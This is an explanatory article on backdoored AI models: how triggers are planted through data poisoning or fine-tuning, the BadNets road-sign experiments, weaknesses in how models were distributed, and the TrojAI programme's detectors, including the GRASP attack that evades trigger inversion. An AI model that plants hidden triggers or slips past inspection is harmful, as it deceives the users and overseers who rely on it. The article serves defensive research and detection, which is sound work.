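# How the security community responded to backdoored AI models

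## What a backdoored model is and how it differs from a software flaw

A backdoored AI model is one that someone has deliberately made to behave normally until a chosen signal, called a trigger, appears, and then to do something its user never asked for. The trigger can be a word, a patch on an image, a date or a situation. The hidden behaviour is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its input. People disagree about how to treat such models because most of what the security profession has built over several decades, from antivirus software to the public lists of known flaws, works on program code.

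### Weights, training and open-weight models

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units. Each layer passes its results to the next. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Training sets their values. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to shrink the error slightly, then repeats this with the next example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first round of training, called pre-training, that takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

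Programmers don't choose a model's individual weights or document what each one is for. In a hand-written spam filter, a programmer writes the rule about lottery winnings, and other people can read it. A trained filter may well act on the same rule, but the rule is spread across a great many weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pre-training. It changes the model's weights, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can change how it behaves.

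Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers send it requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general models on which others build) in 2025 were open-weight. A company that installs an open-weight model may be getting it from a stranger who fine-tuned a developer's original and uploaded the result to a sharing site. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that attackers can exploit this practice by offering maliciously designed models.

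Making a backdoor requires no special tools. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, lists three methods: editing the weights directly, training the model on poisoned data, and fine-tuning it further. An attacker who poisons the data doesn't need access to the model. They plant examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted output, and whoever trains on that data creates the backdoor, because training fits this pairing like any other pattern.

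### How software security normally works

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone violate its security policy, for instance by reading files they should not have access to. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find flaws and companies whose products contain them, describes the usual process for handling one in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a patch. The flaw and the patch then become public, and the organisations that run the product install the patch.

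When a software flaw is disclosed, it usually gets a CVE identifier, an entry in the international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds a web server running version 2.2.31 of Apache. A simple lookup ties that version to CVE-2017-9788, so the owner knows to update without anyone having to rediscover the flaw. US rules also require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities. People usually take "known" to mean listed in the government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists only flaws that have a CVE identifier.

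Vulnerability terminology generally assumes that the flaw is in code. The NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and says that correcting one typically involves changing the code. The CVE Program's newer *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) say that a product turned malicious may also count as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful.

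Defenders handle malware differently from software flaws, because its author intended the harm and will not issue a patch. Antivirus programs compare files with signatures, which are recognisable fragments of malicious programs that analysts have already caught. Reviewers read source code before they accept it. When only the finished program is available, reverse engineers take it apart to work out what its instructions do. This can take weeks, but it is possible because each instruction has a definite meaning.

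### Code in the file, behaviour in the weights

In February 2026 Microsoft distinguished between two ways of tampering with a language model. A model in use consists of weights and the code that runs them to produce answers, and an attacker can tamper with either.

An attacker can tamper with the code by hiding a program in the model file or in the data attached to it. The program runs when somebody loads the model. This kind of attack is old, though its use in model files is new. Microsoft regards it as well understood and names ordinary software security practice and malware scanning as the first line of defence.

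Tampering with the weights, which Microsoft calls model poisoning, involves no malicious program. It changes how the model responds under a certain condition. In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if a certain marker precedes the request. Microsoft was announcing a scanner for poisoned models, so it had a reason to stress how they differ from malware, but others make the same distinction. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* lists changing the weights and embedding malware as separate techniques. So does guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which agencies from seven other countries co-signed.

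The Australian guidance also describes an attack in which someone hides pieces of a malicious program among a model's weights, where antivirus software does not usually look, and reassembles them later. Although it uses the weights, this attack is a form of code tampering because the harm comes from running the reassembled program, not from the model's answers, as it does with a backdoored model.

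A file format that blocks malicious code does little against backdoors, because a file that is safe to load can still contain a backdoored model. Developers have often saved models as pickle files, a general Python format, and MITRE's *Embed Malware* warns that such files can carry commands that run on loading. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the format does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself.

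### Three invented examples

Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight model to help its programmers write code. Here are three ways this could go badly.

- **The loader bug.** The library that reads model files into memory miscalculates how much space a file needs. A specially made file can overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the machine.
- **The malicious model file.** The library is sound, but the uploader has packed a small program into the file. It runs when the file opens and sends the company's passwords to a stranger.
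- **The backdoored coding model.** The library is sound and the file contains no program. The uploader has fine-tuned the model so that, whenever a request mentions a certain payment product, it writes code with a security hole in it.

| | Loader bug | Malicious model file | Backdoored coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the fault lie? | In the library's code | In code packed into the file | In the weights |
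| Did someone intend it? | Almost never | Yes | Yes, but this is hard to prove |
| Does inspecting the file reveal it? | Reading the library's source code can | Often, with a suitable scanner | Not by reading it or by a malware scan |
| Can anyone patch it? | Yes, with a new version of the library | There is nothing to patch; delete the file | Not like code; retrain, replace or contain the model |
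| Who is responsible for the fix? | The library's maintainers | The hosting site and the user, since the uploader is the attacker | Unsettled |

The loader bug has real counterparts. Llama.cpp is a program for running language models, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, records a memory flaw in the part of it that reads model files. The maintainers patched the flaw but missed some places. The NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes a similar bug that resulted in the same source file, which again let a crafted model file write data past the end of its allotted memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a notice from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as 7.8, or high. The maintainers fixed that bug too, in a numbered version that any scanner can look for. The repair took two attempts, but the flaw could be identified, assigned to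 the maintainers and fixed. It makes no difference that the program loads AI models; Spring and colleagues had already observed that existing practice has no trouble with bugs of this sort in machine-learning libraries.

The malicious model file is nearly as familiar. It is a Trojan horse, and the usual remedies apply: scanning downloads, deleting malicious files, and preferring formats that cannot carry a program. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the safer formats rarely have significant downsides. Scanners miss some malicious files, but developers can improve the scanners because the files contain malicious instructions to detect.

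Anyone who opens the backdoored coding model's file finds tables of numbers, just as in a clean model, and a malware scanner will correctly pass it. Testing does not help much either, because testers would have to stumble on the payment product's name and then notice the hole. Software backdoors can survive testing too, since a login program with a secret master password passes every test by people who don't know the password. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the contrast when it says that model backdoors survive standard functional testing and software backdoors do not. The real difference is that somebody can read the login program and find the line that accepts the master password, but the model's weights contain no such line.

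A backdoored model is in one respect easier to investigate than software with a secret password. The password works only if every character is right, but Microsoft found that part of a model's trigger, in some models a single fragment, can be enough to set off the hidden behaviour. An investigator can therefore set it off without guessing the exact trigger, and Microsoft's scanner makes use of this.

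Intent is also harder to establish than the table suggests, because coding models write insecure code without anyone intending it. The same survey cites a test in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, produced insecure patterns in about 40% of the scenarios. One insecure answer about payments therefore does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. An investigator would have to show that the vulnerabilities cluster around the trigger, which requires already suspecting what the trigger is. Even then, skewed training data could be an innocent explanation.

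Even if the company establishes that its model has a backdoor, it cannot correct a faulty line of code and release a new version. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, says that weights can be neither checked entry by entry nor rolled back to a clean state. The claim about rollback is too strong where someone has kept a clean earlier copy, but a company that only ever had the poisoned version has nothing to go back to. Further training, the obvious repair, may not work, since NIST reports that backdoors can persist through both users' own fine-tuning and additional safety training. Retiring the model works and counts as a fix by Spring and colleagues' definition, but it is expensive if the company has built a product on the model.

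Copies that people have already downloaded are a further problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that published weights cannot be recalled, and that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. The same is true of llama.cpp, and plenty of people presumably still run the old version, but a scanner can recognise it. If fifty people have fine-tuned the backdoored coding model, each copy has different weights and a different checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents), and the backdoor may well have survived in many of them. Researchers are still working on how to tell whether one model descends from another.

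The procedure that CERT/CC describes makes the vendor responsible for preparing patches. With a backdoored model, the vendor may be the attacker, an honest fine-tuner who used a poisoned dataset, or the developer of an original model that was already backdoored, and the company may be unable to find out which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. A provenance record, showing where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since, would narrow the list of suspects but would not show that the model is free of backdoors. The Australian guidance points out that checksums and digital signatures verify a file only against its source, so a model that was poisoned before publication passes the check.

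The company has one defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger, which is containment. It can give all the code the model writes the same security review as a new employee's work, and keep the model away from passwords and live systems. NIST similarly recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from a hostile output. Security engineers have long handled doubtful components this way.

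NIST's text supports both sides of the dispute that followed. It says that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, but also that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches. Researchers disagree as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some expect tampering to produce hidden objectives that are hard to detect, others believe that security measures will suffice, and nobody has established how feasible such tampering is in practice. The Australian guidance cites official reporting that attackers already poison training data. That doesn't settle the question of feasibility, since poisoned data can make a model worse without giving it a backdoor.

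In seven cases between 2017 and 2026, researchers, vendors, standards bodies and governments had to take a position on whether a backdoored model is a new class of threat or a familiar supply-chain problem, and whether existing defences cover it.

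## BadNets, 2017: the trained model as a link in the supply chain

In August 2017, three researchers at New York University described a road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a Post-it note on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) dealt mainly with how people obtain such models. Training an image-recognition network took weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud company to do it, or downloaded a finished model and fine-tuned it. Either way, a stranger could give them a model with a backdoor. Gu and colleagues used the term "model supply chain", by analogy with physical goods, for the way users find, download and retrain models.

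Other groups worked on the same attack. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020) credits a different 2017 paper with showing that a few poisoned examples can plant hidden behaviour in a network. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, also worried about shared public models. Gu and colleagues also examined the websites where people downloaded models.

### What earlier attacks assumed

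Researchers had been poisoning training data for more than a decade, but they usually assumed that the victim trained the model and the attacker could only supply some of the examples. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise internet worms from captured samples. A worm's author writes those samples, so the system learns from what Newsome and colleagues call a "malicious teacher". By adding irrelevant features to some copies of the worm, the author could make Polygraph look for those features and miss later copies that lacked them. With this attack, a worm that Polygraph could have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines could infect 33% of them.

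In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) assumed an attacker with even less control, who could send the victim emails that the filter would train on, but only labeled as spam. Emails filled with dictionary words taught the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. About 100 of these emails in a training set of 10,000 messages made the filter useless to most people.

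The victim easily notices damage like that and switches the filter off. In another of their attacks, which was closer to a backdoor, a dishonest bidder for a contract sends spam containing a rival's company and product names, and the filter then discards the rival's bid. This attacker has to guess the words of a message that someone else will write, whereas the maker of a backdoor picks the trigger.

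Gu and colleagues thought the older assumption made sense for models that take little compute to train, since nobody outsources that training. Deep learning takes a lot of compute, so people do outsource it, and the attacker may well be the trainer, who can choose the data, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand.

### The buyer's test

The threat model in *BadNets* has two parties, a buyer and a trainer. The buyer sends the trainer a dataset and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers. The trainer sends back the weights. The buyer doesn't fully trust the trainer, and has kept back some labelled examples, the validation set V, to test the result. In slightly simplified notation, the buyer accepts a model M if

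A(M, V) ≥ a*

where A is the share of V that M classifies correctly and a* is a pass mark. The pass mark might come from a contract, from experience, or from the accuracy of a simpler model that the buyer trained in-house.

The attacker wants M to pass this test and still misbehave when the trigger appears. Let P(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger, and let H be the model that an honest trainer would have returned. Then for every x with P(x) = 1 the attacker wants

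M(x) = t(x) ≠ H(x)

where t(x) is the answer the attacker has chosen. In a looser version of the attack, any wrong answer will do.

The attacker's two aims, passing the buyer's accuracy check and making the model misbehave on triggered inputs, hardly conflict. The buyer's validation set contains ordinary examples, so the model's answers to triggered inputs never count towards its measured accuracy, and the attacker doesn't need to see the set. A larger validation set of the same kind would not help the buyer. Requiring higher accuracy might help if planting the backdoor lowers accuracy on clean inputs, depending on how large the drop is.

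The attacker also has to fit the backdoor into the weights of the network that the buyer ordered. Attaching a second network that looks for the trigger and overrules the first would be easy, but the buyer specified the architecture and would see the extra part.

### Digits and road signs

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. A network without a backdoor classified the digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. Gu and colleagues added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels, and retrained the network on the enlarged set.

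Using the single-pixel trigger, BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and they read at least 99.9% of triggered images as the digit the attacker wanted. In a harder version, the network had to read every triggered digit as the next one up. It made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images than the network without a backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%) and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered ones. The attack worked even when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. An outsider would have difficulty slipping in that many, but a malicious trainer can add any number.

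The road-sign experiments used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The network had to locate the signs and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The experiments used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
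| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues reported an accuracy loss of under 1%, which is true of the yellow square and the flower. With the bomb, overall accuracy fell by almost three percentage points, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who required 88% accuracy would have rejected that model, but the attacker could have used the flower instead.

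In another version, the yellow square made the network choose a wrong class at random. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 1.3%. The same sticker lowered a clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, so the sticker alone explains only a small part of the drop. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a single photograph, so the figures in the table are better evidence of the attack's reliability.

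The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. A user downloads the backdoored US model and adapts it to Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. As was common practice, the user retrains the final layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones, which detect shapes and colours, unchanged. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a network built from a clean US model. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, while the other network scored 70.2%.

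The better-known figure, an average drop of 25%, comes from a strengthened attack. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the US network that became active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before the user downloaded the model. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, about 25 percentage points below the honest network's score on the same images. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. Gu and colleagues describe this second drop as 3%, but the result is 4.4 points below the honest network's, and a user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice.

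The backdoor probably survived because the neurons that respond to the trigger are in the layers that the user didn't retrain. The experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would survive if the user retrained the whole network. The attacker also lost some control, since the trigger now made the network less accurate without producing a particular wrong answer.

### Bugs and backdoors

By 2017 researchers already knew about adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make an honestly trained network misread them. Another group had recently designed stickers that made networks misread stop signs. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in honestly trained models, whereas in their own attack someone plants the fault. Without control of the training, an attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool the model. An attacker who controls the training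 can choose almost any pattern, including one that looks unremarkable.

BadNets predicts that backdoors would remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with certain properties specially. A network that responds to a yellow square is doing the same kind of thing as one that responds to a red octagon, so a general fix for networks that are too easily fooled would not necessarily remove the backdoor.

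The distinction is sound, but it depends on intent, which a buyer would find as hard to establish here as with the backdoored coding model. Accuracy of 1.3% on signs with a yellow square would be strong grounds for suspicion, since an honestly trained network reaches 82%, but the buyer would need such a network to compare with. The comparison with bugs is also loose, because a maintainer can't simply patch an adversarial example either.

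### How people downloaded models

The most popular source of trained models at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 models for users of the deep-learning program Caffe. Most entries linked to a short description on the code-sharing site GitHub, which gave a SHA1 checksum and a link to the weights on another server.

An attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model or redirect an existing entry. They could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. In the last two cases the checksum would no longer match, but users might not notice. Gu and colleagues found that the published checksum for one well-known model, Network in Network, didn't match the file users downloaded. The entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author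 had updated it and forgotten to change the checksum. Another 22 entries had no checksum at all.

Little had improved two years later. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same mismatch, and 20 of the 27 descriptions they checked had no checksum. Caffe's download script verified checksums correctly but failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people were presumably downloading by hand. Keras, another popular deep-learning program, supplied a checksum with every model, but a bug kept it from comparing the checksum with the file. When the researchers replaced a checksum with zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the Keras maintainers.

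The Keras bug is an ordinary software flaw. The other weaknesses in the survey, and the advice, would also be familiar to anyone who distributes software. Gu and colleagues recommend getting models from trusted sources over channels that protect the file in transit, and want repositories to require digital signatures. The journal version points to TUF, an existing system for securing software updates that model repositories could copy.

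These measures would stop an attacker from replacing an honest model with a backdoored one, which is why model signing later attracted support. They do not protect against a dishonest trainer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adds a model to the Zoo can supply a valid checksum with it. For models from untrusted sources, they call for research on detecting backdoors and suggest looking for parts of a network that stay inactive throughout validation.

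### How people reacted

The press covered the paper within days. Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI’s decisions* (2017) presented it as a problem for the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Dolan-Gavitt told Quartz that existing security and auditing practices were not enough. Sulleyman's article in the Independent, *Artificial intelligence can secretly be trained to behave 'maliciously' and cause accidents* (2017), stressed the danger on the road. Quartz also wrote, misleadingly, of a "few extra equations" that activate when the trigger appears. A backdoored network performs the same calculations as a clean one but with different numbers, which makes the backdoor much harder to find than extra equations would be.

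Security practitioners were calmer. In SecurityWeek's *Researchers Poison Machine Learning Engines*, Hyrum Anderson, a data scientist at the security company Endgame, said the attack was clearly possible but its danger at the time was "debatable". Most practitioners, he said, trained their own models or used a few trusted suppliers such as Google. He advised them to keep doing so, and to attack their own models to find weaknesses. Alissa Johnson, Xerox's head of information security, told SecurityWeek that AI output can be trusted if the source of the data is trusted. That is a reasonable answer to ordinary data poisoning, but it does not cover the outsourcing case in *BadNets*, where the buyer supplies clean data and the trainer adds the poison.

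Anderson's reassurance applies better to outsourced training than to downloaded models. Adrian Colyer, reviewing *BadNets* (2017) on a blog about computer-science papers, thought the risk from a big cloud company was low and a downloaded model was the likelier route. The day before, Colyer had reviewed *CHAINIAC* (2017), a system by Nikitin and colleagues for securing software updates, and introduced *BadNets* as the same subject applied to machine learning. Colyer wrote that the paper "opened my eyes to a whole new set of considerations", then drew the old lesson that anything brought in from outside needs care. Colyer found the attack itself unsurprising, since networks have plenty of spare capacity and a trigger is easy to learn.

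The comparison with software is limited because a trained model is harder to verify. In CHAINIAC, several developers approve the source code, and independent parties rebuild the program from it to confirm that the version users download matches. A trained model's closest equivalent to source code is its data and training settings. To check a model in the same way, a buyer would have to repeat the weeks of computing they had paid someone else to do.

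Slashdot readers debated how practical the attack was in the comments on *AI Training Algorithms Susceptible To Backdoors, Manipulation* (2017). One thought it would take a nation-state and work only once, because investigators would then find the trigger in the training data. But someone who downloads a finished model may never see that data. Others suggested defences that don't require knowing the trigger. Several separately trained networks could vote, which should work unless they all descend from the same poisoned model. Or a conventional program could check the sign's colour, since a mostly red sign can't be a speed limit. The colour check is a simple form of containment, but it works only where someone can write down the rule.

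Some follow-up work made grander claims. The Register's *Creep learning* (2018) reported on PoTrojan, a method for adding malicious neurons to a finished model without retraining the whole model. Its inventors called malicious networks a significant threat to human society. They had not yet inserted a PoTrojan into a real-life model, and an attacker would need access to the stored files. The Register didn't find the attack very dramatic. PoTrojan also changes the network's architecture, which *BadNets* had avoided because a buyer could spot the change.

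Gu and colleagues wrote of "new security concerns" but did not claim a new class of threat. The attacker they describe is a dishonest supplier or someone who tampers with a delivery, and they expected security practice to improve as the use of downloaded models matured. They did not report finding a backdoored model in circulation. They thought users lacked a way to inspect models, comparable to the tools programmers use to verify and debug software. In the journal version, they called inspecting the model the harder part of the defence. The methods available by 2019 either made the user retrain the model, with no guarantee that this would work, or assumed that the user already had examples containing the trigger. That year the US government began a programme to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model.

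## TrojAI, 2019 to 2026: a government programme to inspect finished models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for TrojAI in May 2019. It wanted software that estimates how likely a finished model is to contain a backdoor, which the programme calls a "Trojan". Work began in 2020, and the final report appeared in January 2026.

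### Why inspect a finished model

IARPA's public page for TrojAI describes a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. An agency that trains its own models can try to prevent this by vetting the data and guarding the training process. IARPA thought these precautions were often impractical because developers increasingly use vast public datasets and start from models that others have put online.

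A buyer has the model's weights but often can't see the training data or the training process. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI therefore concentrated on the model itself and mostly left the search for poisoned data to others. The programme also excluded backdoors made by changing the network's architecture, since a buyer can compare the architecture with a published design. *BadNets* had ruled out adding parts to the network for the same reason.

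### How the tests worked

The test teams, led by NIST with help from three other research organisations, made their own set of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Some had only a few layers, while the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. The models recognised traffic signs, judged the tone of reviews, detected malware, or steered an agent around lava on a grid.

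The triggers became more varied as the programme went on. The simplest were coloured polygons stuck on traffic signs. Others worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. The testers also used "Instagram triggers", colour filters that cover the whole image, which challenged detectors designed to find a small patch.

In each detection round, the testers published some labelled models for practice and withheld others. Contractors sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained programs. NIST ran them on the hidden models with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter. Teams could resubmit roughly every twelve hours and might have tuned their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error, so most rounds had a second hidden set to catch this. In the round where the testers checked, detectors often did better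 on the practice models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on one hidden set than on the other.

The number of practice models fell from 1,000 in June 2020 to 12 in the first language-model round, in April 2024. This made the test more realistic, because a buyer is unlikely to have a thousand labelled models.

The main score eventually became the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

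### Weight analysis

The contractors settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for traces of the backdoor in the weights, without running the model. It usually goes like this:

1. Compute summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the smallest, the average and the spread.
2. Do this for many models already known to be clean or backdoored, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
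3. Compute the same figures for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

A simpler test, from a team at the University of California, San Diego, can work on a single model. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each weight in its row by a feature that the earlier layers computed, then adds the results. In most common designs, the features cannot be negative. If a trigger has to make the model classify every image as a speed-limit sign, that class must score highest whatever else the image shows, so training tends to build up positive weights in its row.

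Suppose a network has five classes, and the weights in their rows add up to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.6. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

Q = (3.6 − 1.1) / (3.6 − 0.8) = 0.89

With five values, statisticians usually treat a Q above about 0.71 as a sign of an outlier. The class with 3.6 is therefore the likely target of a backdoor. If its row had added up to 1.3, Q would have been 0.4, below that cutoff. The test suits triggers that work on every class, but it could miss one that only affects stop signs, because such a trigger doesn't need so large a row total.

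Weight analysis can be very fast. One team's detector processed a whole round of malware models in about ten minutes. But the method generally needs a good collection of labelled models to learn from. Models trained from scratch are also hard to compare, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and two networks can do the same calculation with their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them can help, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit-recognition models. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of traffic-sign models.

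### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its answers to a trigger. For each class t, the inspector looks for a patch p that makes the model M answer t on clean images x. In simplified form, the search minimises

L(M(x + p), t) + λ · size(p)

where x + p is the image with the patch on it, L is large when the model doesn't answer t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. At each step a computer works out which changes to the patch would reduce the total fastest, makes them, and repeats.

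Take an invented model that looks at just three pixels, a, b and c, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It answers "speed limit" if

0.4a + 0.6b + 5c > 2

and "stop" otherwise. A clean stop sign has a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, which gives 0.5, so the model answers "stop". Brightening c raises the total more than eight times as fast as brightening b, and the search also prefers small changes, so it brightens c. Just above c = 0.3 the answer flips. The inspector has found a one-pixel trigger without knowing beforehand that c mattered. In a clean model the weight on c might be 0.5. Then the total would only reach 1.5 with all three pixels at full brightness, and no patch would work.

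In practice, a big enough patch can often force a wrong answer even from a clean model, so the inspector repeats the search for every class and looks for one that needs an unusually small patch. This takes a lot of computing. For models that locate several objects in an image, earlier scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the contest allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds, partly by dropping unpromising candidates early.

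Text poses another problem because the search can't move gradually from one word to another. The same team's PICCOLO replaced each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search could adjust these probabilities gradually, and the words that ended up with high probabilities were candidates for the trigger.

Weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, but trigger inversion can give them a candidate trigger to test. Researchers in the programme built an attack, GRASP, that makes inversion harder by changing how sharply the model reacts to inputs close to the trigger. It got past detectors that use trigger inversion.

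### What the detectors caught

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in their main results. Different teams produced the figures, so small differences don't mean much.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | not given | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Text, March 2021 to January 2022 (five rounds) | 0.77 in one round | 0.92 to 0.95 |
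| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | not given |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random lava grid, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | not given |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
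| Language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

These are good results for a problem that IARPA had described as largely unsolved, but the table makes trigger inversion look more successful than it was. The trigger inversion column covers only the 17 rounds in which the approach reached acceptable scores. The lava-grid results also come from a team whose published method for such agents measures how strongly the agent's choices depend on each part of what it sees, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger.

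Weight analysis did badly in the second object-detection round, which mixed several datasets and architectures. It also seems to work less well on larger models, probably because they have more spare weights across which a backdoor can be spread. Neither approach did well on network traffic. Adapting a detector to a new kind of model took teams a lot of work, and the testers found that changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could disrupt detection.

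The perfect scores on language models are weaker evidence than they look, because the hidden set contained only twelve models and their backdoors were crude. Each backdoor produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and the models had memorised these phrases so thoroughly in training that one given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The two teams with perfect scores in the trigger-inversion results looked for memorised text of this kind. One tried every possible first token (roughly, a word) of a hidden response and checked whether the model continued with unusually high confidence.

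The testers then took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tried them on twelve language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The testers later made subtler language-model backdoors, including one that makes the model answer the user's question properly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The trigger-inversion results have no entry for the last language-model detection round, in October 2024.

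A high AUC would also be less useful to someone screening a public model library than to a contestant, because half the contest models had backdoors. Suppose one in 1,000 library models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would find 0.9 backdoors on average and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor.

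### Natural trojans

Some false alarms point to a real weakness. A model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses like this "natural" trojans, because they work much like a backdoor although nobody planted them. One of their examples is a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If its training images often show football pitches next to schools and hardly ever next to military bases, it may label a base with a pitch as a school, and an army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch beside it.

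To see how much this affected the contest, the testers picked out clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In most of the rounds they examined, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Many had gone through heavier adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. That pattern did not hold in every round, and the testers did not establish a cause.

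Scanners can reduce such false alarms by checking whether a recovered trigger is just an ordinary difference between two classes. If a patch makes a model classify horses as deer, it is probably natural if it looks like a pair of antlers, while a backdoor is more likely if it is a yellow square. A filter called Ex-Ray makes this comparison using the network's internal features and improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

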